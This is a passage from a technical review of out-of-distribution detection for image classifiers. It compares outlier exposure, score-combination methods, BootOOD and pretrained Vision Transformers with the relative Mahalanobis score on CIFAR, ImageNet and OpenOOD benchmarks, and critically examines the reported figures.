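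These near outliers are unusual. The ones generated from ImageNet contain jumbled pieces of familiar objects but no recognisable object, whereas an automobile shown to a CIFAR-100 classifier is a coherent object that is not one of its classes.

Mukhoti and colleagues then trained two networks on CIFAR-100 with outlier exposure, using SVHN, CIFAR-10 or the generated images as auxiliary outliers. The last four columns give AUROC in percent on each test set. A dash marks a test set that was used for training.

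| Network | Auxiliary outliers | Accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Generated | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 79.52 | 80.97 | 78.98 | 56.38 | 79.52 |
| ResNet-50 | SVHN | 78.79 | – | 79.95 | 60.45 | 80.02 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 78.98 | 82.97 | – | 62.60 | 83.11 |
| ResNet-50 | Generated | 78.82 | 87.02 | 81.65 | – | 84.40 |
| Wide ResNet | None | 80.46 | 81.46 | 80.54 | 62.69 | 81.84 |
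| Wide ResNet | SVHN | 80.13 | – | 82.97 | 64.44 | 82.77 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 79.70 | 84.45 | – | 64.52 | 82.98 |
| Wide ResNet | Generated | 79.92 | 87.23 | 84.31 | – | 85.63 |

On Tiny ImageNet, which no network saw in training, the generated images did best for both networks, followed by CIFAR-10 and then SVHN. For the Wide ResNet, however, CIFAR-10 leads SVHN by only 0.21 points, and Mukhoti and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs for this experiment. The first row also lists 79.52 as both the accuracy and the Tiny ImageNet score. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, so the ResNet-50's gains over no exposure on Tiny ImageNet are a little uncertain.

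On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, the generated images added 2.7 points for the ResNet-50 and 3.8 for the Wide ResNet, compared with 0.3 points from 80 Million Tiny Images in 2018. The closeness of the outliers cannot explain all of this improvement, because SVHN's house numbers, which are not close to anything in CIFAR-100, added 1.0 and 2.4 points on the same pair. The rest may come from the general effect of discouraging overconfidence or from chance. The generated images beat SVHN by 1.7 and 1.3 points, which is a fairer estimate of what their closeness contributed.

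These results conflict less with those of 2018 than they appear to. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that CIFAR-10 hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier, and here it added between 1 and 4 points on SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, which is small compared with the 15-point average gain from a broad collection. They had also found that GAN images made worse auxiliary outliers than that same broad collection. Mukhoti and colleagues compared their generated images only with two narrow datasets, and they used a stronger generator and a filter. Neither study compared generated near outliers with a large, varied set of photographs on the same network.

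### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

The original auxiliary set, 80 Million Tiny Images, was no longer available when Mukhoti and colleagues ran their experiments. The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020) reports that Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane had found racist and misogynistic labels in it. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, its creators Bill Freeman, Antonio Torralba and Rob Fergus apologised, took it offline and asked other researchers to delete their copies. In a statement that The Next Web quotes, they attributed the labels to an automated procedure that had collected images for nouns from WordNet, a large dictionary database. They said the collection was too big, and its images too small, to clean reliably by hand.

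The usual replacement is 300K Random Images, a cleaned subset available on the code page of Hendrycks and colleagues. They removed images that had divisive metadata or belonged to classes in CIFAR, Places or LSUN (another scene dataset). PyTorch-OOD's *Outlier Exposure*, an example in a software library for OOD detection, uses this subset to train a CIFAR-10 classifier. Removing the overlapping classes makes CIFAR tests fairer, because the auxiliary set should no longer contain the automobiles that a CIFAR-100 classifier must later reject. It also removes some of the nearest outliers the classifier could have learned from, so results with the two auxiliary sets are not directly comparable.

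## Outlier exposure on benchmarks with separate training and test outliers

The 2018 experiments excluded the test images from the auxiliary set, but not the test classes. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues required training and test outliers to share no classes. The first version lacked this rule, and they write that the overlap made detection a trivial form of supervised classification.

Under the stricter rule, outlier exposure (OE) still gave the best near-OOD results on all three in-distribution datasets where Zhang and colleagues tested it. But its largest gain, on CIFAR-100, probably comes mostly from test images from the same source as the training outliers. Other researchers found that OE often made detection worse on larger datasets.

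### The auxiliary sets

To get training outliers for the CIFAR classifiers, Zhang and colleagues took the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 that are related to CIFAR's classes in WordNet. They call the remaining 597 classes TIN-597. Despite its name, TIN-597 shares no classes with Tiny ImageNet, which is one of the two near-OOD test sets for each CIFAR classifier. The other is whichever of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the classifier was not trained on.

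ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K, and its auxiliary outliers are the remaining 800 classes (ImageNet-800). Its near-OOD test sets are SSB-hard and NINCO. Zhang and colleagues provide no auxiliary outliers for ImageNet-1K. They found it hard to collect images that don't overlap with the test outliers, and they knew of no method that had trained successfully with outliers at that scale.

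The benchmark also sets aside validation outliers, which researchers use to tune methods and choose which saved version of a network to test. For both CIFAR sets, these are 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that don't appear in the test.

### Near and far results

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, for 100 epochs on each ID set and averaged three runs. The table gives AUROC in percent for OE and some of the strongest methods that use no outliers in training. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant before the softmax. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole from the distance to the nearest class. LogitNorm fixes the length of the logit vector during training, and VOS trains on artificial outliers it generates among the embeddings.

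| ID set | Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbour | 90.64 | 92.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | LogitNorm | 92.33 | 96.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | OE | 94.82 | 96.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 80.27 | 77.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 80.91 | 79.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | Relative Mahalanobis | 80.15 | 82.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | VOS | 80.93 | 81.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | OE | 88.30 | 81.41 |
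| ImageNet-200 | MSP | 83.34 | 90.13 |
| ImageNet-200 | Temperature scaling | 83.69 | 90.82 |
| ImageNet-200 | ASH | 82.38 | 93.90 |
| ImageNet-200 | VOS | 82.51 | 91.00 |
| ImageNet-200 | OE | 84.84 | 89.02 |

Compared with MSP, OE improved near-OOD detection by 6.8 points on CIFAR-10, 8.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on ImageNet-200. No other method improved detection much on CIFAR-100, where the best post-hoc score, maximum logit, reached 81.05%. OE's lead over the next-best method was smaller on CIFAR-10, where RotPred, which also trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated, reached 92.68% without any outliers. OE lowered classification accuracy by about half a point on each ID set.

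On the CIFAR sets, OE beat MSP on far outliers by 5.3 and 3.7 points, but it didn't beat the best methods that need no outliers. On ImageNet-200, it made far-outlier detection worse by 1.1 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that outlier data doesn't seem to help with far outliers, which is a little too strong for the CIFAR results.

Training on outliers did not always improve detection. MCD, which trains two output layers to give different predictions on outliers, and UDG, which groups unlabelled images to find the outliers among them, used the same TIN-597 images. On CIFAR-100 they reached 77.07% and 78.02% on near outliers, worse than MSP on an ordinary network. UDG also cut accuracy on ImageNet-200 from 86.37% to 68.11%.

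### Tiny ImageNet and the sister CIFAR set

After outlier exposure, the CIFAR-100 classifier detected near outliers about seven points better than far ones. Near outliers should be harder to detect, so this suggests that the classifier had learned something specific to one of the near test sets. Zhang and colleagues likewise attribute OE's lead on CIFAR-100 to the similarity between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet.

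The near-OOD figure of 88.30% is the mean of the AUROCs on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Since neither can exceed 100%, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 must be at least 76.6%. MSP without outlier exposure gets between 75.4% and 80.5% on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 in the studies described earlier, so the benchmark's average is compatible with outlier exposure giving no gain on that pair.

A more likely split can be guessed from the results with other auxiliary sets, which had improved the AUROC on this pair by 0.3 to 3.8 points. If TIN-597 gave about the same improvement, starting from roughly 80%, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 would be 80 to 84%, and Tiny ImageNet would have to be at 93 to 97% to produce the average. Most of the eight-point gain would then come from Tiny ImageNet.

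TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet share no classes, but both consist of shrunken ImageNet photographs, while CIFAR's images come from a different collection. A network can therefore reduce its loss on TIN-597 by learning what shrunken ImageNet photographs look like. This would help it reject Tiny ImageNet images regardless of what they show, but not CIFAR-10 images, which have the same origin as CIFAR-100's. Using Tiny ImageNet images as validation outliers also slightly favors that dataset, because the chosen version of the network is the one that does best on them.

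The evidence for a real gain is stronger with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. OE's near-OOD average of 94.82% means that its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was at least 89.6%, even if it reached 100% on Tiny ImageNet. MSP averaged 88.03% over the same two sets, so OE probably helped on both. This agrees with the 2018 results, in which OE improved detection with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, but not the reverse.

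Outlier exposure gives its smallest gain, 1.5 points, on ImageNet-200, even though SSB-hard and ImageNet-800 both come from the larger ImageNet collection. The ID images come from it too, so knowing that an image is from ImageNet doesn't help in deciding whether it is an outlier. The gain is real, since results varied by less than 0.2 points between runs, but temperature scaling achieves 0.35 of those 1.5 points without retraining.

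### Small and large benchmarks

Wang and colleagues compared OE with ordinary training on small and large datasets. In the small-dataset experiments, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used 300K Random Images, the cleaned subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, as auxiliary outliers. OE raised the average MSP result over six far outlier sets from 93.41% to 98.57%, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

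Zhang and colleagues exclude one of those six sets, a resized version of the scene dataset LSUN, from their benchmark because visible artefacts make its images trivial to detect. OE also didn't reach a near-perfect average with CIFAR-100 as the ID set, raising it only from 78.73% to 79.60%. Scores rose from 83.56% to 93.88% on house numbers and from 78.38% to 87.76% on textures, but fell by four to seven points on three sets of scene images.

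Wang and colleagues also ran open-set tests. In one, the classifier learned six CIFAR-10 classes and had to reject the other four. OE raised AUROC from 91.78% to 96.29%. The 300K images come from the same collection as CIFAR but should contain none of its classes, so neither a difference in image source nor shared classes easily explains the improvement. This is the best evidence among these experiments that outlier exposure can help with unfamiliar near outliers, although the test was small, with only ten classes in total. In a similar test on Tiny ImageNet, OE lowered the MSP result from 79.82% to 78.67%.

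For the large datasets they used a ResNet-50 and two auxiliary sets, Places (scenes) and YFCC15M (about 15 million photographs from Flickr). The ID sets were ImageNet-1K and three collections of closely related classes: bird species, car models and aircraft types. For each ID set, the classifier had to reject new classes of the same general kind, divided into easy and hard ones. The table gives AUROC using the maximum logit as the score.

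| Unknown classes | No outliers, easy / hard | OE with Places, easy / hard | OE with YFCC15M, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.28 / 75.05 | 82.42 / 75.58 | 79.37 / 72.55 |
| Birds | 88.29 / 79.33 | 79.16 / 73.83 | 75.19 / 70.28 |
| Cars | 94.03 / 82.24 | 91.02 / 78.69 | 84.03 / 71.34 |
| Aircraft | 90.65 / 82.55 | 88.38 / 79.19 | 74.20 / 66.63 |

OE made detection worse overall. The eight entries average 84.05% without training outliers, 81.03% with Places and 74.20% with YFCC15M. The paper reports even lower averages for the two OE versions, 80.81% and 71.12%, but these don't match its own entries.

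ImageNet is an exception, as exposure to Places improved detection there by 2.1 points on the easy classes and 0.5 on the hard ones. The losses are concentrated in the specialised datasets, where the classifier has to distinguish one bird or aircraft from another, a skill that pictures of kitchens and beaches are unlikely to teach. Scale alone does not explain these results, because OE with Places hurt detection most on the bird dataset, which has only 200 species, far fewer classes than ImageNet-1K.

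YFCC15M may also have done worse because it contained images from the ID classes. Its 15 million Flickr photographs will include many birds, cars and aircraft, some of them from ID classes unless someone removed those images. Any that remained would cause the same conflict as the ID-class images left in 80 Million Tiny Images.

Wang and colleagues recommend maximum logit and energy, which stayed among the best scores at every scale. For new classes, however, their advantage over MSP was negligible on the large datasets. With ordinary training, MSP reached AUROCs of 80.16% and 75.01% on ImageNet's easy and hard unknowns, and maximum logit reached 80.28% and 75.05%. The clear gains were on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, which show known classes in corrupted images and in drawings or other artistic styles. Maximum logit raised AUROC from 64.63% to 67.92% on ImageNet-C and from 80.53% to 86.71% on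 ImageNet-R. Both datasets test for detecting a change of style, which is a different ability from detecting a new class.

The choice of score mattered more after training with YFCC15M. On ImageNet's easy unknowns, MSP reached 68.44% and maximum logit reached 79.37%. So some of the lost performance seems to come from how the softmax represents what the network has learned, and a different score can recover it.

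### Overlap between auxiliary and test outliers

Wang and colleagues argue that OE does well when the auxiliary outliers lie close to the test outliers in the network's feature space. In their view, this explains the difference between small and large benchmarks, because such auxiliary data is easy to find for CIFAR but hard for ImageNet.

They measured closeness in several ways. The most direct was a nearest-neighbour distance. They scaled every embedding to length 1, found the K auxiliary images closest to each test outlier, and averaged the distances:

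$$\mathrm{Dist}=\frac{1}{K\,|D_{\mathrm{ood}}|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D_{\mathrm{ood}}|}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} d(z_i,a_{i,k})$$

Here $z_i$ is the embedding of test outlier i and $a_{i,k}$ is the embedding of its k-th closest auxiliary image. They also computed the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of images within each set with their similarity across the two sets. It is zero when the two distributions match. On both the small and large benchmarks, detection got worse as either distance grew.

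In another check, they pooled the ID images with the auxiliary images and looked up the nearest neighbours of individual test outliers. The neighbours of textures and scenes came from the auxiliary set on the small benchmarks, but often did not on the large ones.

These measurements show a correlation over a modest number of datasets, and the large and small benchmarks differ in many other ways, including image size and the number of classes. The neighbour look-up is also hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues used networks they had already trained with OE. This training pushes auxiliary outliers away from the ID classes. If the network also pushes unfamiliar test outliers away, the two groups may well end up near each other, so their closeness could be a result of good detection as much as a cause of it.

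Wang and colleagues provided stronger evidence by repeating the CIFAR-10 experiments with only the auxiliary data changed, from the 300K images to YFCC15M. The table gives AUROC with MSP as the score.

| Test | No outliers | OE with 300K images | OE with YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six far outlier sets, average | 93.41 | 98.57 | 97.53 |
| Six CIFAR-10 classes vs the other four | 91.78 | 96.29 | 90.17 |
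| Four CIFAR-10 classes vs 50 from CIFAR-100 | 90.20 | 98.70 | 88.17 |

The choice of auxiliary set mattered much more for near outliers than for far ones. It made a difference of about one point on far outliers, but six and ten points on the two open-set tests, where OE with YFCC15M was worse than no exposure.

It is less clear that closeness to the *test* outliers is what matters. In these open-set tests, the ID images, the test outliers and the 300K images all come from the same collection, so the 300K images are close to both other groups. Perhaps they work well because they resemble the ID images in style, so the network cannot separate the two by resolution or colour and has to learn something about their content. YFCC15M comes from a different source and would allow that shortcut. This explanation would match what Hendrycks and colleagues found with preprocessed text.

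If OE depends on the auxiliary outliers being close to the test outliers, it will be of limited use against unanticipated outliers, but if similarity to the ID images is enough, a developer can choose similar auxiliary images without knowing what the outliers will be. The shortcut explanation also fits the OpenOOD results, where TIN-597 and CIFAR come from different sources. Testing the two explanations properly would require auxiliary sets that match the ID images in style but vary in how close their classes are to the test classes.

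### Mixing outliers with ID images

Several researchers have tried to make outlier exposure less dependent on the particular auxiliary images. MixOE blends each auxiliary outlier x′ with an ID image x and trains the classifier on the blend, with a target that is blended in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x',\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y+(1-\lambda)U$$

Suppose there are four classes and λ is 0.6. The uniform part of the target contributes 0.1 to every class, so the target is 0.7 for the class of the ID image and 0.1 for each of the others. The classifier's confidence should therefore fall gradually as an image moves away from the ID data, including in the region between the ID data and the auxiliary outliers, where a near outlier might lie.

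MixOE improved little on MSP in OpenOOD v1.5. It reached 88.73% on near outliers for CIFAR-10 and 80.95% for CIFAR-100, each 0.7 points above MSP and well below plain OE. The comparison with OE may be unfair. If much of OE's lead comes from recognising shrunken ImageNet photographs, blending would weaken that cue, because every blended outlier also contains part of a CIFAR image. MixOE would then lose points on Tiny ImageNet without necessarily being worse at recognising new classes. Even so, its gain over MSP is small, and the later work on diverse auxiliary outliers also found it weak on near outliers.

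### Training against the worst nearby outliers

DAL takes a different approach to the mismatch between auxiliary and real outliers. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the method trains on the worst outliers within a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution that lies within a given distance of the auxiliary one. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the images of one distribution to turn it into the other. In terms of the original OE loss, the objective is roughly

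$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ID}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\sup_{Q:\,W(Q,\mathrm{aux})\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim Q}\big[H(U;p)\big]$$

The supremum picks out the shift of the auxiliary outliers that makes the classifier most confident, and training reduces its confidence there. This also prepares the classifier for real outliers within radius ρ of the auxiliary ones, even though they were not in the training data. A related method, DOE, perturbs the embeddings to search for similar harmful shifts.

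Near outliers make ρ hard to choose because they lie close to the ID classes. A radius large enough to move an auxiliary image to an automobile may also move it to a pickup truck, which is an ID class. The classifier would then learn to be less confident on that class. A smaller radius avoids this but may not reach the near outliers.

### Choosing scores with auxiliary outliers

Auxiliary outliers can also help choose a detector without changing the classifier. Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, searched for combinations of up to four scores from a set of 28 post-hoc scores. One of their methods for combining scores calculates the share of ID images that are no more outlier-like than the new image on every chosen score. A high share marks the new image as an outlier.

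On the OpenOOD near-OOD tests, Novello and colleagues' best combinations of scores improved on the best single score, from 90.7% to 91.1% for CIFAR-10, from 80.4% to 82.2% for CIFAR-100, and from 83.8% to 88.3% for ImageNet-200. The ImageNet-200 result isn't comparable with OE's 84.84%, because they used a larger network and had access to the outlier classes when choosing the combinations. For all three datasets, they chose the combinations using half of the test outliers and tested them on the other half.

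They then repeated the search with OpenOOD's auxiliary outliers, which share no classes with the test data. Many of the resulting combinations still balanced near and far detection better than any single score did. This procedure is more realistic, and it has the practical advantage that poorly chosen auxiliary outliers can at worst lead to a poor choice of detector, without damaging the classifier.

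### Synthetic outliers from the ID embeddings

*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) makes artificial outliers by mixing the embeddings of ID images from different classes, instead of using real outliers. The method relies on neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training. The embeddings of each class gather tightly around their class mean, and the class means lie at the same distance m from a common centre, at equal angles to one another. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(C − 1).

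A mixture of two class means is then always closer to the centre than the means themselves. If λ is the share of the first class, the squared distance from the centre is

$$m^2\left[1-2\lambda(1-\lambda)\left(1+\frac{1}{C-1}\right)\right]$$

For CIFAR-100, an equal mixture lies at about 0.70m from the centre, and a mixture of 90% and 10% lies at about 0.90m. BootOOD trains an extra output layer to sort the mixtures into several shells inside the usual ID distance, and penalises mixtures that point in the direction of any class. After training, it discards the extra layer and detects outliers with an ordinary post-hoc score.

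This design assumes that near outliers fall between classes. Some probably do, but an image of an automobile may fall in the middle of the pickup truck class if the network never learned a feature that separates the two.

On OpenOOD's near outliers, BootOOD reached 92.40% for CIFAR-10, 83.09% for CIFAR-100 and 84.16% for ImageNet-200. Classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 also improved, from 77.19% to 78.89%. Wang, Qin and colleagues report that on CIFAR-100 BootOOD beat every method they tested, including OE. However, Zhang and colleagues report 88.30% for OE on CIFAR-100, more than five points above BootOOD, and their OE figures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 are also higher than BootOOD's.

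Some of the competing methods appear to have gone wrong in the BootOOD experiments. LogitNorm classified only 59.56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its AUROC on near outliers was 65.64%, compared with 92.33% in OpenOOD v1.5. RotPred's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80.19%, compared with 95.35% in OpenOOD v1.5. The OpenOOD figures are therefore a safer comparison, although Tiny ImageNet poses a separate problem for OE's lead on CIFAR-100.

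BootOOD's results also depend heavily on the final score. The paper uses the length of the embedding for CIFAR-10, the entropy of the class probabilities for CIFAR-100, and MSP for ImageNet-200. Wang, Qin and colleagues say they chose these scores using validation data that contained only ID images, but it is unclear how such data could show which score detects outliers best.

BootOOD trains its artificial outliers to have short embeddings, so the length score should benefit most from the method. The length score gets 92.40% on CIFAR-10 but only 43.09% on CIFAR-100, which is worse than guessing. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's plot for CIFAR-100, where outliers have clearly shorter embeddings than ID images. With MSP as the score, BootOOD reaches 89.17%, 82.31% and 84.16% on the three ID sets, which is between 0.8 and 2.0 points better than MSP on the ordinary networks in OpenOOD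 v1.5.

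## Pretrained Vision Transformers on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10

In the experiments described so far, outlier exposure reached at most 84.31% AUROC on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. Fort and colleagues reached 96.23% in 2021 without using any outliers in training. They trained on CIFAR-100 starting from a network that had already learned to classify the much larger ImageNet-21K. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika had already found in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) that pretraining improved outlier detection in older kinds of network.

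### The experiment

Most of the networks were Vision Transformers (ViTs). A ViT cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every patch's vector using information from all the others. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so they have to be enlarged to the network's input size, which adds no detail. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022), enlarged them to 384×384 pixels, which gives 576 patches of 16×16 pixels.

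Fort and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained network by continuing to train all of its weights on CIFAR-100 or CIFAR-10. They left out data augmentation (random changes to the training images) because they got better embeddings without it. They computed the MSP and Mahalanobis scores in the usual way.

The table gives their results in percent. ViT-B/16 is a medium-sized ViT with 16-pixel patches, and R50+ViT-B/16 first passes the image through a convolutional ResNet-50. BiT is a purely convolutional ResNet, and its R101x3 version is deeper than R50x1 and three times as wide. Like a ViT, MLP-Mixer works on patches, but it combines them with fully connected layers instead of attention. DINO is a ViT pretrained without labels.

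| Network | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis / MSP | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis / MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 | 87.01 | 81.71 / 81.15 | 97.47 | 95.52 / 85.87 |
| BiT R101x3 | 91.55 | 90.10 / 83.69 | 97.36 | 94.55 / 85.34 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 90.40 | 95.31 / 90.22 | 97.58 | 97.85 / 96.28 |
| ViT-B/16 | 90.95 | 95.53 / 91.89 | 98.10 | 98.42 / 97.68 |
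| R50+ViT-B/16 | 91.71 | 96.23 / 92.08 | 98.70 | 98.52 / 97.75 |
| ViT-B/16, stopped early | 88.71 | 93.05 / 88.82 | – | – |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 88.95 | 88.78 / 81.25 | – | – |

The earlier best detector misordered about 15% of pairs of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images, while a pretrained Vision Transformer with the Mahalanobis score misordered fewer than 4%. Most of this improvement does not depend on the Mahalanobis score, since plain MSP misordered only about 8% (an AUROC of 92.08%). The two scores differ more when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. The detector then wrongly flags 18.73% of the CIFAR-100 images with the Mahalanobis score and 37.73% with MSP.

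The near outliers were also no longer the hardest to detect. The same network reached only 93.95% on the scene photographs of Places365, which are supposedly far outliers, perhaps because CIFAR-100 also has scenery classes.

### What causes the gain

Accuracy is one possible explanation, because more accurate classifiers often detect outliers better. When Fort and colleagues stopped fine-tuning ViT-B/16 early, its accuracy was 2.2 points lower and its AUROC 2.5 points lower. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports a third result for the same architecture, with an accuracy of 89.91% and an AUROC of 94.42%. The three results lie almost on a straight line, with AUROC rising about 1.1 points for each point of accuracy.

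However, accuracy does not explain the differences between architectures. The larger BiT network classified CIFAR-100 slightly more accurately than ViT-B/16, but its AUROC was 5.4 points lower.

The labels used in pretraining also seem to matter. DINO learns without labels, by matching its outputs for different views of the same picture. After fine-tuning, it classified CIFAR-100 about as well as the ViT whose training Fort and colleagues had stopped early, but its AUROC was 4.3 points lower with the Mahalanobis score and 7.6 points lower with MSP. It still did better than the earlier best of 85%, so labels cannot account for the whole gain.

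The comparison with DINO may not isolate the effect of labels. Fort and colleagues describe their DINO network as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but the networks DINO's developers released were pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet-1K. If Fort and colleagues used one of those, the two networks they compared differed in the amount of pretraining data as well as in the labels. Self-supervised networks have also improved since then. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests three sizes of DINOv3, a successor to DINO, on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 and other pairs, and argues that detection without labels becomes workable as such networks grow.

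The effect of architecture is the hardest to isolate. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K did little for the smaller BiT network, whose MSP result of 81.15% is only one point above the 80.14% that Ren and colleagues got from a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 alone. ViT-B/16 gained far more from the same pretraining data. MLP-Mixer does almost as well without attention, so attention is not the reason. Convolution does not seem harmful in itself, since the best network in the table begins with a ResNet-50.

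Fort and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps ViT and MLP-Mixer more than it helps BiT. That may well be true, but they did not train a ViT or an MLP-Mixer on CIFAR-100 alone, so their results cannot show how much of the gain comes from pretraining rather than the architecture. The networks' pretraining settings and procedures may also have differed.

Later results suggest that the training recipe matters a lot. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested eight CIFAR-100 classifiers on six outlier sets, including CIFAR-10, and reported the average FPR95 with ID images as the positive group. With the Mahalanobis score, three ResNet-type networks had an FPR95 between 76.63% and 79.48%, while a small ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K had 25.51%. DeiT3-S, which has nearly the same architecture as that ViT and the same pretraining data but a different recipe, had 41.99%. With MSP, DeiT3-S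 was slightly better than the ViT, at 48.92% against 52.17%. The recipe therefore seems to have affected the shape of the embeddings more than the class probabilities.

Müller and Hein attribute this to the lengths of the embeddings. In networks where the Mahalanobis score does badly, these lengths vary much more than they would if every class followed a normal distribution with the shared covariance, and images with short embeddings are scored as typical regardless of their content. Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each embedding by its length before computing the means and the covariance. It lowered the average FPR95 for each of the eight classifiers, to 18.58% for the small ViT and 31.72% for DeiT3-S. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz also found that Mahalanobis results can change substantially with the pretraining data and how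 a network is fine-tuned.

Fort and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes a network less likely to rely on shortcuts, simple cues that are enough to separate the training classes. This fits the toy example from the first section, where a network that only had to separate two classes could drop the coordinate that identified the outlier. A network that has to separate thousands of classes needs many more features, and some of them may later distinguish an automobile from a pickup truck. ImageNet-21K also has classes for many of the objects in CIFAR-10, a problem discussed in a later section.

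But having more features is not enough. Before fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis score of Ren and colleagues' ViT-B/16 reached only 67.19% on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, below the 74.91% of the Wide ResNet that had not been trained on ImageNet. The large gain appeared only after fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues argue that the pretrained embedding contains many features unrelated to the difference between ID images and outliers, and that these outweigh the useful ones.

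### Relative Mahalanobis distance

To reduce the influence of those features, Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance. It fits one extra normal distribution, the background, to all the training embeddings regardless of class, and subtracts the distance to it:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(x)=\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)\;-\;(z-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

The first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, and $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of the background. A high value indicates an outlier. Apart from constants, the formula compares the embedding's probability under the nearest class with its probability under the training data as a whole.

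Ren and colleagues used a simulation to show why this helps. The embeddings have 1,024 coordinates, with a standard deviation of 0.25 along each. The two classes have means of −1 and +1 along the first coordinate and identical means along the others. The outliers are centred at −3 and +3 along the first coordinate, eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds about 8² = 64 to their squared distance.

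The other 1,023 coordinates add about 1,023 to each image's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45. The difference between these contributions for two randomly chosen images has a standard deviation of about 64, as large as the signal. The ordinary Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 83.13%.

Along those 1,023 coordinates, the background distribution is practically the same as the class distributions, so the subtraction cancels their contribution. The first coordinate still contributes because the background covers both classes and is therefore much wider there. An outlier at +3 has a squared distance of 64 to the nearest class and about 8.5 to the background, a difference of 55.5. An ID image at its class mean gets 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. In the simulation, relative Mahalanobis separated the two groups perfectly.

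The Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 showed a similar pattern. CIFAR-10 images were farther from the classes than CIFAR-100 test images along the 120 directions in which the embeddings vary the most, but about equally far along the rest. Distance to the background alone had an AUROC of 52.88%, barely better than guessing, so it is mostly noise for these near outliers. Ren and colleagues also tried keeping only the directions with the most variation. The best cut-off, 76 directions, gave an AUROC of 79.72%, but finding it required labelled outliers, whereas relative Mahalanobis reached about 81% without tuning.

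But the subtraction can discard useful evidence about far outliers, such as house numbers, because they may be unusual along directions that all the ID classes share. In the two-coordinate example from the first section, the outlier at (4, 3) was six standard deviations from its nearest class along the coordinate that did not separate the classes. Its squared distance is 36 to that class and 36.8 to the background, so its relative distance is −0.8. The ordinary picture at (4.5, 0.5) has a relative distance of −1.0, so the clear difference between the two has almost disappeared.

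The table gives Ren and colleagues' AUROCs, in percent, for Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and MSP. CLIP is a network pretrained on images and their captions. Networks without fine-tuning have no MSP score because they have no output layer for the CIFAR classes.

| Network | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis / relative / MSP | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis / relative / MSP |
|---|---|---|
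| Wide ResNet, no pretraining | 74.91 / 81.01 / 80.14 | 88.49 / 89.71 / 89.27 |
| ViT-B/16, not fine-tuned | 67.19 / 79.91 / – | 84.88 / 89.73 / – |
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | 71.40 / 81.83 / – | 83.57 / 91.19 / – |
| BiT R50x1, fine-tuned | 81.37 / 84.60 / 81.04 | 94.57 / 94.94 / 85.65 |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 94.42 / 93.09 / 92.30 | 99.87 / 98.82 / 99.50 |

Relative Mahalanobis helped most where plain Mahalanobis was weak. It improved the ViT without fine-tuning by 12.7 points, but only to about the level of the Wide ResNet. For the fine-tuned ViT, it was 1.3 points worse than plain Mahalanobis. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had already removed most of the irrelevant features, leaving little for the subtraction to correct.

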